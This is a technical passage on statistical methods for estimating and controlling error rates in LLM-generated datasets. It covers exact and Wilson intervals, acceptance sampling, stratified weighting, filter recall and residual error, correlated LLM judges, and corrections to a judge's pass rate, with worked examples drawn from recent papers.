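Even flawless verdicts support a claim about the unread texts only if the reviewed texts were chosen at random. In a simple random sample, every text has the same chance of selection. Reviewers who open the first 200 files may see the output of just a few prompts, and reviewers who pick articles that look odd will overestimate the error rate. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that, although software for detecting likely errors helps a team find texts to repair, the error rate among the texts it selects can be far from the rate in the corpus.

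The natural estimate of the error rate is the number of defective texts divided by the number read. In MANYFAKE, 449 drafts remained after removing those with the kinds of defect the filters targeted. Of these, 18 were unverifiable, so the estimate is 4.0%. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. If many samples were drawn and a 95% interval computed from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

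Klie and colleagues recommend the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its lower limit is the error rate at which 449 texts would include 18 or more defects only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which they would include 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A computer finds both limits by searching:

P(18 or more defects, if the true rate is 2.4%) = 2.5%

P(18 or fewer defects, if the true rate is 6.3%) = 2.5%

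The interval therefore runs from 2.4% to 6.3%. In a corpus of 6,798 texts, that would be very roughly 160 to 430 defective ones.

This range would apply to the published MANYFAKE only if the 449 texts were a random sample of it, but they were first drafts from before the filtering and rewriting. The range also accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes.

### Why the usual formula fails near zero

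Many statistics courses teach a simpler interval, the Wald interval, which treats the estimate as if it followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For an estimated rate p from n texts, it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

This works well when p is near 50%, but a good corpus has an error rate near zero. The Wilson interval, which uses a corrected version of the same approximation, stays close to the exact one:

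| Defects found | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 449 | 2.2% to 5.8% | 2.6% to 6.2% | 2.4% to 6.3% |
| 1 of 80 | −1.2% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 6.7% | 0.0% to 6.8% |
| 0 of 80 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 4.6% | 0% to 4.5% |

If a sample of 80 texts contains one defect, the Wald interval for the error rate extends below zero, which is impossible. If the sample contains no defects, both ends of the interval are zero, which implies that the whole corpus is free of defects, though 80 good texts can't show that.

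*Binomial Confidence Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, by Marchesin and Silvello, tested the Wald and Wilson intervals on a knowledge graph, a database of facts each stored as a subject, a relation and an object. The paper simulated 1,000 audits of 1,386 facts with a known accuracy of 99%. Each audit checked at least 30 facts and stopped once the 95% interval had a margin of error of 5 percentage points or less. The Wald interval contained the true accuracy in only 20% of the audits, while the Wilson interval contained it in 99%.

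The stopping rule explains most of the failures. At 99% accuracy, a sample of 30 facts has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of containing no errors. When it contains none, the Wald interval has zero width, so the audit stops immediately and reports an accuracy of exactly 100%. On a second set of facts, which was 91% accurate, Wald intervals contained the true accuracy in 82% of audits and Wilson intervals in 98%.

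Klie and colleagues prefer the exact interval, although it tends to be somewhat wider than necessary, because they would rather read a few extra texts than overstate the precision. For most corpora, the choice between exact and Wilson intervals matters far less than avoiding the Wald interval.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewers find no defects in 80 texts, the number that each MANYFAKE reviewer read for each strategy. The lower limit must be zero, so the whole 5% risk of error can go into the upper limit. This one-sided bound is the error rate at which 80 good texts in a row would have a 5% chance:

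(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 3.7%.

The final corpus averages 1,133 articles per strategy, so a strategy could still contain about 40 defective articles even if a sample of 80 had none. Dividing 3 by the number of texts read gives nearly the same upper bound on the error rate.

The same calculation gives the number of texts that a team must read, without finding a single defect, to support a claim about the whole corpus with 95% confidence:

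| Claim about the corpus | Texts to read without finding a defect |
|---|---|
| Under 5% defective | 59 |
| Under 2% defective | 149 |
| Under 1% defective | 299 |
| Under 0.5% defective | 598 |

### Small corpora and large ones

These calculations use the binomial distribution, which treats the corpus as infinite. Reviewers draw from a finite corpus and never read the same text twice, so each text they read leaves fewer that could contain an unseen defect. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this.

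If reviewers read a random 100 of 200 generated articles about Elmsworth and find no defects, the 95% binomial upper bound on the defect rate is 3.0%, or just under 6 articles. If the corpus contained 5 defective articles, the chance that all of them were in the unread half would be 3%, and if it contained 4, the chance would be 6%. The hypergeometric bound is therefore 4 articles, or 2%.

Klie and colleagues advise using the binomial distribution only when the corpus is at least ten times as large as the sample. MANYFAKE meets this condition, with 480 texts read for a corpus of 6,798. A sample of 300 texts from a batch of 1,000 would be too large.

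Once a corpus is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects the precision of the estimate. Marchesin and Silvello needed an average of 116 facts to reach a margin of 5 points on the set of 1,860 facts that was 91% accurate. On a synthetic set of 101 million facts that was 90% accurate, they needed 131. Readers can therefore learn little about precision from "We checked 1% of the corpus" unless they also know the number of texts.

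The required precision affects the sample size much more. For a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5%, Klie and colleagues calculate that a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points and a sample of 200 about 2.75. They consider both too imprecise to be useful. Estimating a 4% error rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,500 texts from a very large corpus. It takes about 1,200 from a corpus the size of MANYFAKE, because the sample is then a sizeable part of the whole.

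### Accepting or rejecting a corpus

A team may not need to know the error rate if all it has to decide is whether to release a corpus or send it back for repair. Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, is a method for making that decision. Klie and colleagues propose it for datasets that people build in batches. The team first sets two error rates and two risks:

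| Choice | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable rate | An error rate at which the corpus should pass | 2% |
| Unacceptable rate | An error rate at which it should fail | 5% |
| Producer's risk | The highest tolerable chance of rejecting a corpus at the acceptable rate | 5% |
| Consumer's risk | The highest tolerable chance of accepting a corpus at the unacceptable rate | 20% |

The example uses the more relaxed of the two sets of values that Klie and colleagues tested. A single-sampling plan consists of the number of texts to read and the maximum number of defects the team will tolerate. To find the plan, the team starts by allowing no defects and raises the limit until some sample size meets both risk requirements. For a large corpus, a limit of 7 defects fails because the consumer's risk requires at least 204 texts and the producer's risk allows at most 200. A limit of 8 works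 with 226 texts, so reviewers read that many and accept the corpus if they find 8 or fewer defects.

The plan gives these results for different true error rates:

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 96% |
| 3% | 76% |
| 4% | 45% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 6% | 7% |

(Klie and colleagues print a plan of 425 texts and 8 defects for these settings in a batch of 1,000. That plan would reject about half of all batches with an error rate of 2%, so it appears to be a misprint.)

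The plan gives no guarantee for error rates between the two chosen rates, a range statisticians call the indifference zone. Klie and colleagues simulated this with film reviews in which about 2% of the labels were wrong. A strict plan, with limits of 1% and 3%, accepted some samples and rejected others. For a collection of news sentences with 6.4% errors, both strict and relaxed plans rejected almost every sample.

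An accepted corpus could still have a true error rate above the "unacceptable" 5%. One that just passes, with 8 defects in 226 texts, has an exact interval of 1.5% to 6.9%. The consumer's risk of 20% is the chance that the plan accepts a bad batch, but the share of accepted batches that are bad also depends on how often the generator produces bad ones. Suppose nine in ten of a model's batches have an error rate of 5% and the rest 2%. The plan accepts 20% of the bad batches and 96% of the good ones, so 65% of the batches it accepts are bad. A team whose generator usually produces bad batches needs a stricter plan.

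Double sampling can reduce the number of texts reviewers need to read. The team starts with a smaller sample, accepts the corpus if that sample contains very few defects, and rejects it if the sample contains many. If the count falls in between, the team reads a second sample and decides on the combined total. Reviewers can also stop as soon as the outcome is certain, which is called curtailment. Under the 226-text plan, they can reject the corpus at the ninth defect, which they would reach after about 90 texts on average if 10% of the corpus had errors. However, stopping at the ninth defect makes the simple error rate a biased estimate. Klie and colleagues therefore advise reading the whole first sample of a double plan even if the outcome is already certain.

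Sequential sampling revisits the decision after every text. If the true rate lies in the indifference zone, sampling could continue almost indefinitely, so Klie and colleagues stop when the sample reaches the size used in the single-sampling plan and apply that plan's limit.

They report that acceptance sampling can reduce the required sample by up to 50% compared with confidence intervals while giving the same statistical guarantees. The reduction comes mainly from curtailed sequential plans, and double sampling without early stopping usually needs at least as many texts as single sampling. The claim of equal guarantees is also somewhat overstated, because the comparison depends on the interval widths they chose (a margin of 1 point for the strict settings and 2 for the relaxed ones), and a pass does not give later users an estimate of the error rate. A team that plans to publish an error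 rate should review the larger sample.

### An official pass rate

A Chinese national standard includes a sampling plan for generative AI training data in an appendix of reference methods. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect in November 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

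For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 randomly selected items, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of those items must pass. An item passes if it has none of the safety risks listed in the standard, such as incitement, discrimination and invasion of privacy. The list also includes "false and harmful information", but an ordinary factual error would not make a text fail. The standard's 96% therefore measures something quite different from MANYFAKE's 96%.

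The human check is a single-sampling plan with 4,000 items and a limit of 160 failures. The standard does not state the two risks, but they can be calculated. Data with a true failure rate of 3.5% would pass about 96% of the time, and data with a rate of 4.5% would pass about 7% of the time. At exactly 4%, data would pass about half the time. This plan distinguishes between similar failure rates much better than the 226-text plan, but it requires reading almost 18 times as many texts.

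Other rules in the standard are less exact. A provider must not use a data source if a random sample shows that more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, but the standard doesn't set a size for that sample. If a provider checked only 20 items, one bad item would be allowed, and a source with 10% bad content would pass 39% of the time. For data that teaches a model to perform tasks, people must check a sample of every batch and redo the whole batch if they find any inaccurate content, but again the standard sets no sample size. Checking 50 items would send back 64% of batches with a 2% error rate, but checking 10 would send back only 18%, so a provider can avoid most of the rework by checking fewer items. CSET also considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition in China's AI industry.

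### Weighting groups by their size

A simple random sample may contain very few texts from a small but important class. To draw a stratified sample, the team divides the corpus into groups and samples randomly from each. The MANYFAKE reviewers did something similar by reading 80 articles for each strategy. To estimate the error rate of the whole corpus, the team multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of the corpus, not of the sample, and adds the results.

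This matters most when reviewers concentrate on doubtful texts. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes a set of English tests that LLMs translated into Indian languages. An LLM judge scored every translation, and a model corrected those that scored too low. Native speakers then reviewed all the items that still failed, plus a random 20% of those that passed. Of the passing items they reviewed, they judged 26.9% invalid. Of the failing items, 54.8% needed changes and the rest were acceptable.

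The published pass rates (89.8% at first, then 48.5% of the corrected items) imply the size of each group:

| Group | Share of all items | Share of reviewed items | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic check | 94.7% | 78% | 26.9% |
| Still failed after correction | 5.3% | 22% | 54.8% |

Counting every needed change as a fault, simply pooling the reviewed items would give an error rate of 33%. Weighting by each group's share of all items gives

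0.947 × 26.9% + 0.053 × 54.8% = 28.4%.

The released version includes the reviewers' corrections, but four-fifths of the passing items had no human reviewer. If these are faulty as often as the items in the random sample, about a fifth of the released items are still faulty.

Quality also varied greatly by language. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali items valid, compared with 49.2% of the Urdu items and 46.6% of the Tamil items. A single average would hide this from anyone testing a model in Tamil. However, the paper does not state whether these figures combine the random sample with the items reviewed because they had failed. If they do, a language with many failed translations will look worse than it is. Across all languages, reviewers found 45.2% of failed items acceptable, which is close to the Tamil figure, so an unusually large share of failed items might explain much of Tamil's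 low result. Separate results for the random sample would show whether it does.

The review also shows why an edit should not automatically count as an error. Native speakers changed 60.3% of the Nepali items but considered nearly all of them valid, so many of the changes must have improved translations that were already valid.

### When the reviewer is unsure

A sample can also contain items that the reviewer cannot decide. *SynthAVE* contains 12,726 generated product labels, each stating whether a product's description supports a given detail, such as its colour. 21 LLM judges (seven models with three prompts each) voted on every label. An expert decided the 1,416 cases in which the majority contradicted the original label. The other 11,310, or 88.9%, entered the dataset automatically.

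To test the automatic cases, an expert checked 400 of them. The expert overturned 12 labels and was unsure about 6, which allows three error rates:

| Treatment of "unsure" | Calculation | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 12 / 400 | 3.0% |
| Leave out | 12 / 394 | 3.0% |
| Count as wrong | 18 / 400 | 4.5% |

Leaving out the undecided items means assuming that they are wrong as often as the others, which is doubtful because reviewers are usually unsure about the hardest items. The first and last rows give the lower and upper limits, however many of the 6 undecided items are actually wrong.

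The sample also needed weighting. It contained 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed and 300 on which they were split, but unanimous labels make up 40.8% of the automatic cases. All 12 overturned labels were among the 300. The estimate for the automatic cases is therefore

0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4.0% = 2.37%,

and for the whole dataset, if the expert was right about every contested label,

0.889 × 2.37% = 2.1%.

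According to the paper, counting the 6 unsure labels as wrong raises the final estimate from 2.1% to 3.0%. But the same weighting gives 3.2% if all 6 had split votes, and more if any were unanimous, because each unanimous label in the sample represents more of the dataset. The difference between 2.1% and 3.2% is about 130 labels.

The published interval for the error rate, 1.0% to 3.3%, is also too optimistic. It treats the error rate among unanimous labels as zero because the expert overturned none of 100. By the calculation for clean samples, that rate could be as high as 3.0%, which would add about one percentage point to the overall error rate.

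A second expert, who could not see the earlier verdicts, relabelled the same 400 items and would have overturned only 5, all of them split votes. With the same weights, this gives a final error rate of 0.9%. The choice of expert moved the estimate about as much as the treatment of unsure items. However, the paper also reports that the two experts gave different labels to only 5 of the 400 items. If so, their counts of overturned labels could not differ by 7, so the paper may have counted overturned labels in two different ways.

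For MANYFAKE, the treatment of undecided items matters even more than sampling error, because all 18 of the remaining flags were for unverifiable claims.

### Errors that come in groups

If reviewers draw texts at random one by one, the sample gives a valid interval even when the defects have a common cause. The interval may not be valid if they draw texts in groups or count several items from the same text. Klie and colleagues advise choosing a unit large enough to keep related errors together, such as a whole sentence instead of a labelled phrase within it.

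Suppose reviewers check 20 claims in each of 20 articles. That makes 400 claims, but wrong claims tend to cluster in the same articles. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between claims in the same article. For groups of m claims, the sample is worth its nominal size divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 400 claims provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. An interval calculated as if all 400 were independent would be less than half as wide as it should be.

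Checking groups can still be worthwhile, because a reviewer who has already read an article or looked up a person can check further claims quickly. Marchesin and Silvello assumed that a reviewer needs 45 seconds to identify the subject of a fact and 25 seconds to check each fact about it. At those speeds, on the facts that were 91% accurate, checking up to three facts per subject took an average of 1.60 hours for 128 facts, while checking facts drawn one by one took 2.13 hours for 116. They averaged the accuracy of the sampled subjects and based the margin of error on how much accuracy varied between subjects, so related errors widened the interval.

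When defects share a cause, a team may be able to remove them all at once. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained programming models on tasks, solutions and tests that other models had written. The expected answer to each test came from a majority vote among generated solutions. When the team checked 150 randomly chosen tasks by hand, 12.7% (19 tasks) had wrong expected answers, with an exact interval of about 8% to 19%. In 94% of these cases, the expected answers were empty because the task asked for a function without specifying the format of its input and output.

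Tasks with this fault had useless tests, while the others had very few errors, so the average of 12.7% describes neither kind well. Before building the final training set, Wu and colleagues added a simple rule that rejects tests with empty answers.

If the rule removed 18 of the 19 faulty tasks and no good ones, 1 of the remaining 132 tasks (0.8%) would be faulty, with an exact confidence interval extending up to 4.1%. But that estimate would come from recounting the old sample, as MANYFAKE's 96% probably did, and only a new sample of the filtered tasks could confirm it.

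## Automatic filters and the errors they leave behind

An automatic filter can check every text in a corpus. X-Coder's rule against empty test answers is one of the simplest. For refusals, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three more general methods: a keyword search, a classifier (a small model trained to sort texts into fixed classes), and an LLM judge. All of these filters keep some defective texts and discard some good ones, but they make these mistakes on different texts.

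| Filter | Catches | Often misses | May wrongly discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or pattern rule | Stock refusals, tags, placeholders | Indirect refusals, corrections, falsehoods | Good texts that contain a listed phrase |
| Trained classifier | Refusals in varied wording | Defects outside its training | Texts that partly comply |
| LLM judge without sources | Refusals, corrections, texts off the topic | Plausible falsehoods, omissions | Hedged but usable texts |
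| LLM judge with sources | Contradictions of the sources | Misleading framing | True details missing from the sources |

A phrase list can catch refusals because models tend to decline in similar words. It can't catch factual errors in the same way, because false statements use the same vocabulary as true ones. "The lane opened in May" and "The lane opened in June" differ by one ordinary word, and only the council's report on Elmsworth, which the filter doesn't use, shows which is right. A phrase list can also discard a good article because it quotes the mayor saying "I'm sorry about the delay".

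*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic methods of detecting refusals with three human annotators on responses to 450 prompts. A phrase list matched the annotators' consensus on 90.0% of responses, and the trained classifier WildGuard matched it on 96.3%. These figures exclude responses on which the annotators disagreed. Some of those complied only in part, and WildGuard labeled them refusals. Both methods would probably do worse on a real corpus, which contains such texts.

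LLM judges handle unfamiliar wording better, but they can mistake hedged answers for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a phrase search and a small LLM judge to find refusals in the output of 26 models. Three annotators then reviewed a random sample of 500 texts that the judge had flagged. By majority vote, they found that 136 of the texts (27.2%) contained a real answer, typically a rating inside a long hedge.

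LLM judges tend to be too lenient about correctness. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in which judges reliably accept valid outputs but often accept invalid ones too. A judge that is strict about refusals therefore may not be strict about facts.

### The residual error rate

Three numbers determine how many errors remain after filtering. Let e be the raw defect rate, s the filter recall, and f the share of good texts that the filter wrongly discards. Defective texts that survive make up e(1 − s) of everything generated, and good texts that survive make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The yield is the sum of the two, and the residual error rate is

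e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

Suppose a model writes 1,000 articles, with e = 10%, s = 80% and f = 5%:

| | Generated | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Good | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

The yield is 87.5% and the residual error rate is 20 / 875 = 2.3%. The filter discards only 5% of the good articles, but 36% of the discarded articles are good because most articles were good before filtering. The 27.2% in *The Alignment Veto* is also a share of the flagged texts, so it doesn't give f.

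The error rate that remains after filtering depends on the share of articles that were defective beforehand. With the same filter, the residual rate would have been 8.3% if 30% of the articles had been defective, and 0.4% if 2% had been. In the second case, three-quarters of the discarded articles would have been good. Estimating the residual error rate in one corpus from a recall figure measured on another therefore requires the raw defect rate of the first.

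Average recall also doesn't show which kinds of defects remain. Suppose that 60 of the 100 defective articles are refusals and 40 contain subtle falsehoods. A filter that removes every refusal and half of the falsehoods has a recall of 80%, but the 20 defective articles left all contain subtle falsehoods. Running the filter again would achieve little, since it has already missed these articles. Similarly, MANYFAKE's filters did not target unverifiable claims.

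### Votes among judges

Several judges can vote on each text, and the voting rule then sets the balance between yield and purity. The table assumes that 10% of texts are defective and that three judges, each with the recall of 80% and false-discard rate of 5% used above, make their mistakes independently:

| Discard the text if | Filter recall | Good texts discarded | Yield | Residual error rate |
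|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge rejects it | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| All three reject it | 51% | 0.01% | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| At least two reject it | 90% | 0.7% | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| At least one rejects it | 99% | 14% | 77.2% | 0.1% |

When texts are easy to replace, discarding one after a single rejection looks attractive. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a similar rule to filter out refusals. It asked one judge twice about each text and discarded the text if either answer was "yes".

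Real judges do much less well than the table suggests, because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula given earlier for claims from the same article, ten such votes are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

independent ones. The errors were even more closely correlated among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies.

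Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation between errors of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

Voting cannot correct an error that every judge makes. *STRIVE* (2026) tested 11 judge configurations on items graded for plausibility. In one set of 30 items, all 11 got the same 5 wrong. A majority vote among the five weaker configurations was right on 33% of the items, while the best of the five alone was right on 47%.

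Voting still has some value if the judges differ enough. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), mixed groups of models gave less biased ratings of sentiment and toxicity than single models did. Adding a second judge brought the largest gain, and each further judge added less. In SynthAVE, labels were also more reliable when all 21 judges agreed than when they split. It therefore seems reasonable to use two or three judges from different model families and spend the rest of the budget on human checks.

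### Checking the discarded texts

People should read random samples of both the kept texts, to measure the residual error rate directly, and the discarded texts, to see how much good material the filter removes. Calculating the filter's recall also requires the discarded sample.

Suppose a filter keeps 8,750 of 10,000 articles. Reviewers read 300 kept articles and find 7 defective (2.3%), then read 100 discarded ones and find 64 defective. That implies about 204 defective articles among the kept and 800 among the discarded, so

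e = 1,004 / 10,000 = 10.0%

s = 800 / 1,004 = 80%

f = 450 / 8,996 = 5.0%.

The recall estimate is rough because it depends on 7 articles. The exact interval for 7 out of 300 runs from about 0.9% to 4.8%, which would put recall between 66% and 91%.

Another way to cover both groups is to have people label a random sample before the filter runs. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, did this for a test of LLM judges. Their program generated pairs of customer-service conversations and instructed the agent to behave better in one than in the other, for instance by being friendlier. The label records which one should be better. Two small LLMs then checked each pair in turn without seeing the label, and the program discarded the pair if either model preferred the wrong conversation. Human annotators, three per pair, judged 150 pairs from before the filtering:

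| Pairs | Number | Label matches the human majority | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 110 | 73.3% |
| Rejected by the first judge | 36 | 14 | 38.9% |
| Rejected by the second judge | 10 | 8 | 80.0% |
| Retained | 104 | 88 | 84.6% |

The first judge accounted for nearly all the improvement, raising the share of valid labels from 73.3% to 84.2%. The second added only 0.4 points, removing 2 invalid pairs and 8 valid ones. A review of only the retained pairs would not reveal this loss of valid pairs. Together, the judges removed 24 of the 40 invalid pairs (60% recall) and 22 of the 110 valid ones (20%), leaving a residual error rate of 15.4%.

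The three annotators were unanimous on only 51% of the pairs, so the human verdicts are uncertain, and some of the 16 retained labels counted as errors may be right.

The sample also covers only first attempts. When a judge rejected a pair, the program retried the task up to twice, and 230 of the 1,000 pairs in the final dataset came from these retries. The judges accepted 68% of first attempts, 45% of second attempts and 36% of third attempts. In the human-checked sample they accepted 40% of the invalid pairs, so at that rate even a batch of only invalid pairs should have passed more often than the third attempts did. The 40% comes from a small sample, which may explain part of the gap, but the judges probably also behaved differently on the harder tasks that needed retries. The 84.6% figure may not hold for the 230 pairs that came from retries.

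Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, also checked a filter on unfiltered items. Their test suite, PROBCT, combines facts from databases into small logical tests. One example is that if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal. An LLM judge kept an item only if its statements were grammatical, unambiguous, true and about well-known things. Two annotators and the judge each assessed 50 unfiltered items of every type:

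| Type of test | Accepted by both annotators | Accepted by the judge | Share of the judge's items that each annotator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 43 | 28 | 100% and 100% |
| Forward implication | 39 | 22 | 91% and 95% |
| Mutual exclusivity | 42 | 38 | 95% and 97% |
| Negation | 31 | 23 | 96% and 96% |
| Spatial exclusivity | 23 | 25 | 88% and 92% |

The last column supports Richardson and colleagues' conclusion that items that pass the filter are reliably correct. But the judge also rejected 15 of the 43 good transitivity items and about half of the good forward implications. Across all five types, it discarded roughly 30% of the items that both annotators accepted.

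The effect of that loss depends on which items the judge discarded. Richardson and colleagues had 2,000 candidates of each type, so they could lose many and still have enough. If the judge discarded good items more or less at random, the dataset only became smaller. If it kept certain subjects or sentence patterns more often than others, the test now covers a narrower range than its makers intended.

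### Filters that remove the hard cases

Filtering can change what a corpus contains, as it did in *MUCH*, a multilingual test for detecting false claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled every claim in 6,448 generated answers as correct or incorrect, and the team kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims. This left 4,873 answers (75.6%) but only 60.8% of the claims, so the discarded answers had more claims on average than those kept.

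This filter raised agreement between human annotators from a kappa of 0.797 to 0.922, measured on separate random samples. Much of that gain came from removing answers that are hard to judge. *MUCH* removed them to avoid penalising detection systems for ambiguous claims or unreliable labels.

The rule removed long answers disproportionately, because one disagreement was enough to remove the whole text. The paper's main text gives 5.30 as the average number of claims in the removed answers, but its appendix gives the same figure for all answers before filtering. The totals imply that the removed answers averaged 8.5 claims, twice the 4.26 in those that remained.

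The filter also changed each model's share of the answers. Before filtering, four models had each written a quarter of them. The published shares imply that 84% of Gemma 3's answers passed the filter, compared with 69% of those from the larger of two Llama models. When a retained Gemma answer contained an error, 68% of its claims were wrong on average, compared with 42% to 47% for the other models. Judges may agree more easily about an answer that is almost entirely wrong.

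A system that scores well on *MUCH* has therefore shown that it can handle fairly short answers with clear-cut claims, but it will probably do worse on unfiltered output.

Labels that both GPT models agree on can still be wrong. After filtering, the human annotators agreed with each other more closely (0.922) than either did with the automatic labels (0.821 and 0.848). The models probably share some errors, which a filter based on their agreement can't remove. *MUCH* found that the remaining disagreements often occurred when the supplied Wikipedia page lacked the necessary information; the human annotators could consult other pages.

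### A fresh sample after every change

Most filters, including those for MANYFAKE and X-Coder, target errors that the team found in an earlier sample, so reviewers need to check a new sample of the surviving texts to find the remaining errors. They need to check another sample after any rewriting, because rewriting can introduce claims, remove the intended falsehood or change which label is correct.

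Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, built a dataset of answers in which a model misreports what a tool, such as a currency converter, has returned. Three LLM judges checked the labels in the test portion, and examples stayed in if at least two judges approved. This left 11,606 examples, or 90.6%. Ten annotators then checked 50 random examples each:

| Label | Meaning | Labels confirmed |
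|---|---|---|
| Clean | The answer is faithful and complete | 97% |
| Undergeneration | The answer leaves out something the user needed | 97% |
| Answer mismatch | The answer contradicts the tool's output | 96% |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds unsupported content | 93% |
| Missing tool | The answer refers to an action that no available tool can perform | 90% |

The human check is more informative than the figures for the vote, which are inconsistent. The judges individually rejected 0.3%, 3.2% and 4% of the examples. Since an example was dropped only if two judges rejected it, the vote can have removed at most 3.5%, not the reported 9.4%. Perhaps some examples were dropped because a judge returned no usable verdict.

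Ivanov and colleagues noticed that 99% of the "missing tool" answers ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have identified the category from those words alone. They replaced the wording, added similar offers to clean answers, and gave those clean examples the tools that made the offers valid. A detector could also have identified two of the categories by answer length. To fix this, they had a model rewrite the context around those answers, leaving their text unchanged, so that the answers became clean.

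These were sensible repairs to faults that a reviewer reading one example at a time could hardly have noticed. But if the work happened in the order the paper describes, the 90% for "missing tool" refers to wording that is no longer in the dataset, and human reviewers did not check the new clean examples. Reviewing another 50 or 100 examples per category from the finished files would have shown whether the repairs introduced new errors.

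### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A team can also use an LLM judge to estimate the quality of a corpus without discarding anything. The judge's pass rate, p, is usually biased, but a subset with human labels makes it possible to correct it. Let θ be the true share of good texts, q₁ the share of good texts that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of defective texts that it rejects. (In the earlier notation, q₁ is 1 − f and q₀ is s.) The judge accepts most of the good texts and some of the defective ones, so

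p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and corrects the results of imperfect screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 93% of a corpus, and the human labels show that it accepts 97% of good texts and rejects 70% of defective ones. Then

θ = (0.93 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.67 = 94.0%.

The corpus contains slightly more good texts than the judge's pass rate suggests, because the judge wrongly rejects 2.8% of the corpus and wrongly accepts 1.8%. If the team discarded everything the judge rejected, 1.9% of the remaining texts would be defective (1.8 / 93).

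The least reliable value is q₀, the share of defective texts the judge catches, because a good corpus contains few defective texts to estimate it from. Suppose people label 200 random texts and find 12 defective, of which the judge caught 8. The exact 95% interval for q₀ is 35% to 90%. With the other values unchanged, the corrected pass rate could then be between 87.5% and 95.4%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and recommend labelling a small pilot set before choosing how many good and defective texts to add. If a team collected the extra defective texts only from those the judge rejected, q₀ would come out as 100%, because the judge has by definition caught every defective text in that group. Medical researchers call this verification bias. To avoid it, a team has to look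 for defective texts among the accepted ones too, and weight the two groups by their size.

Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction. It takes the judge's pass rate for the whole corpus and adds the difference between the human and the judge's pass rates on the labelled sample. If people accept 188 of the 200 texts and the judge accepts 186 (182 good and 4 defective), the estimate is

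93% + (188 − 186) / 200 = 94.0%.

The two methods agree here, but they aren't equally precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance in large samples. They also describe a tuned version that gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. Their formulas give these approximate margins for the example, if the corpus is very large:

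| Method, with 200 human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.0 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±2.6 points |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than one based on the human verdicts alone. The judge helps most when good and defective texts are about equally common, which is usually not the case after filtering. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and likewise found that none was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone.

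Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that its labelled texts can come from outside the corpus, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the corpus, including its share of defects. Rogan–Gladen requires only that q₀ and q₁ stay the same, so in principle a team can measure them once and reuse them for later batches.

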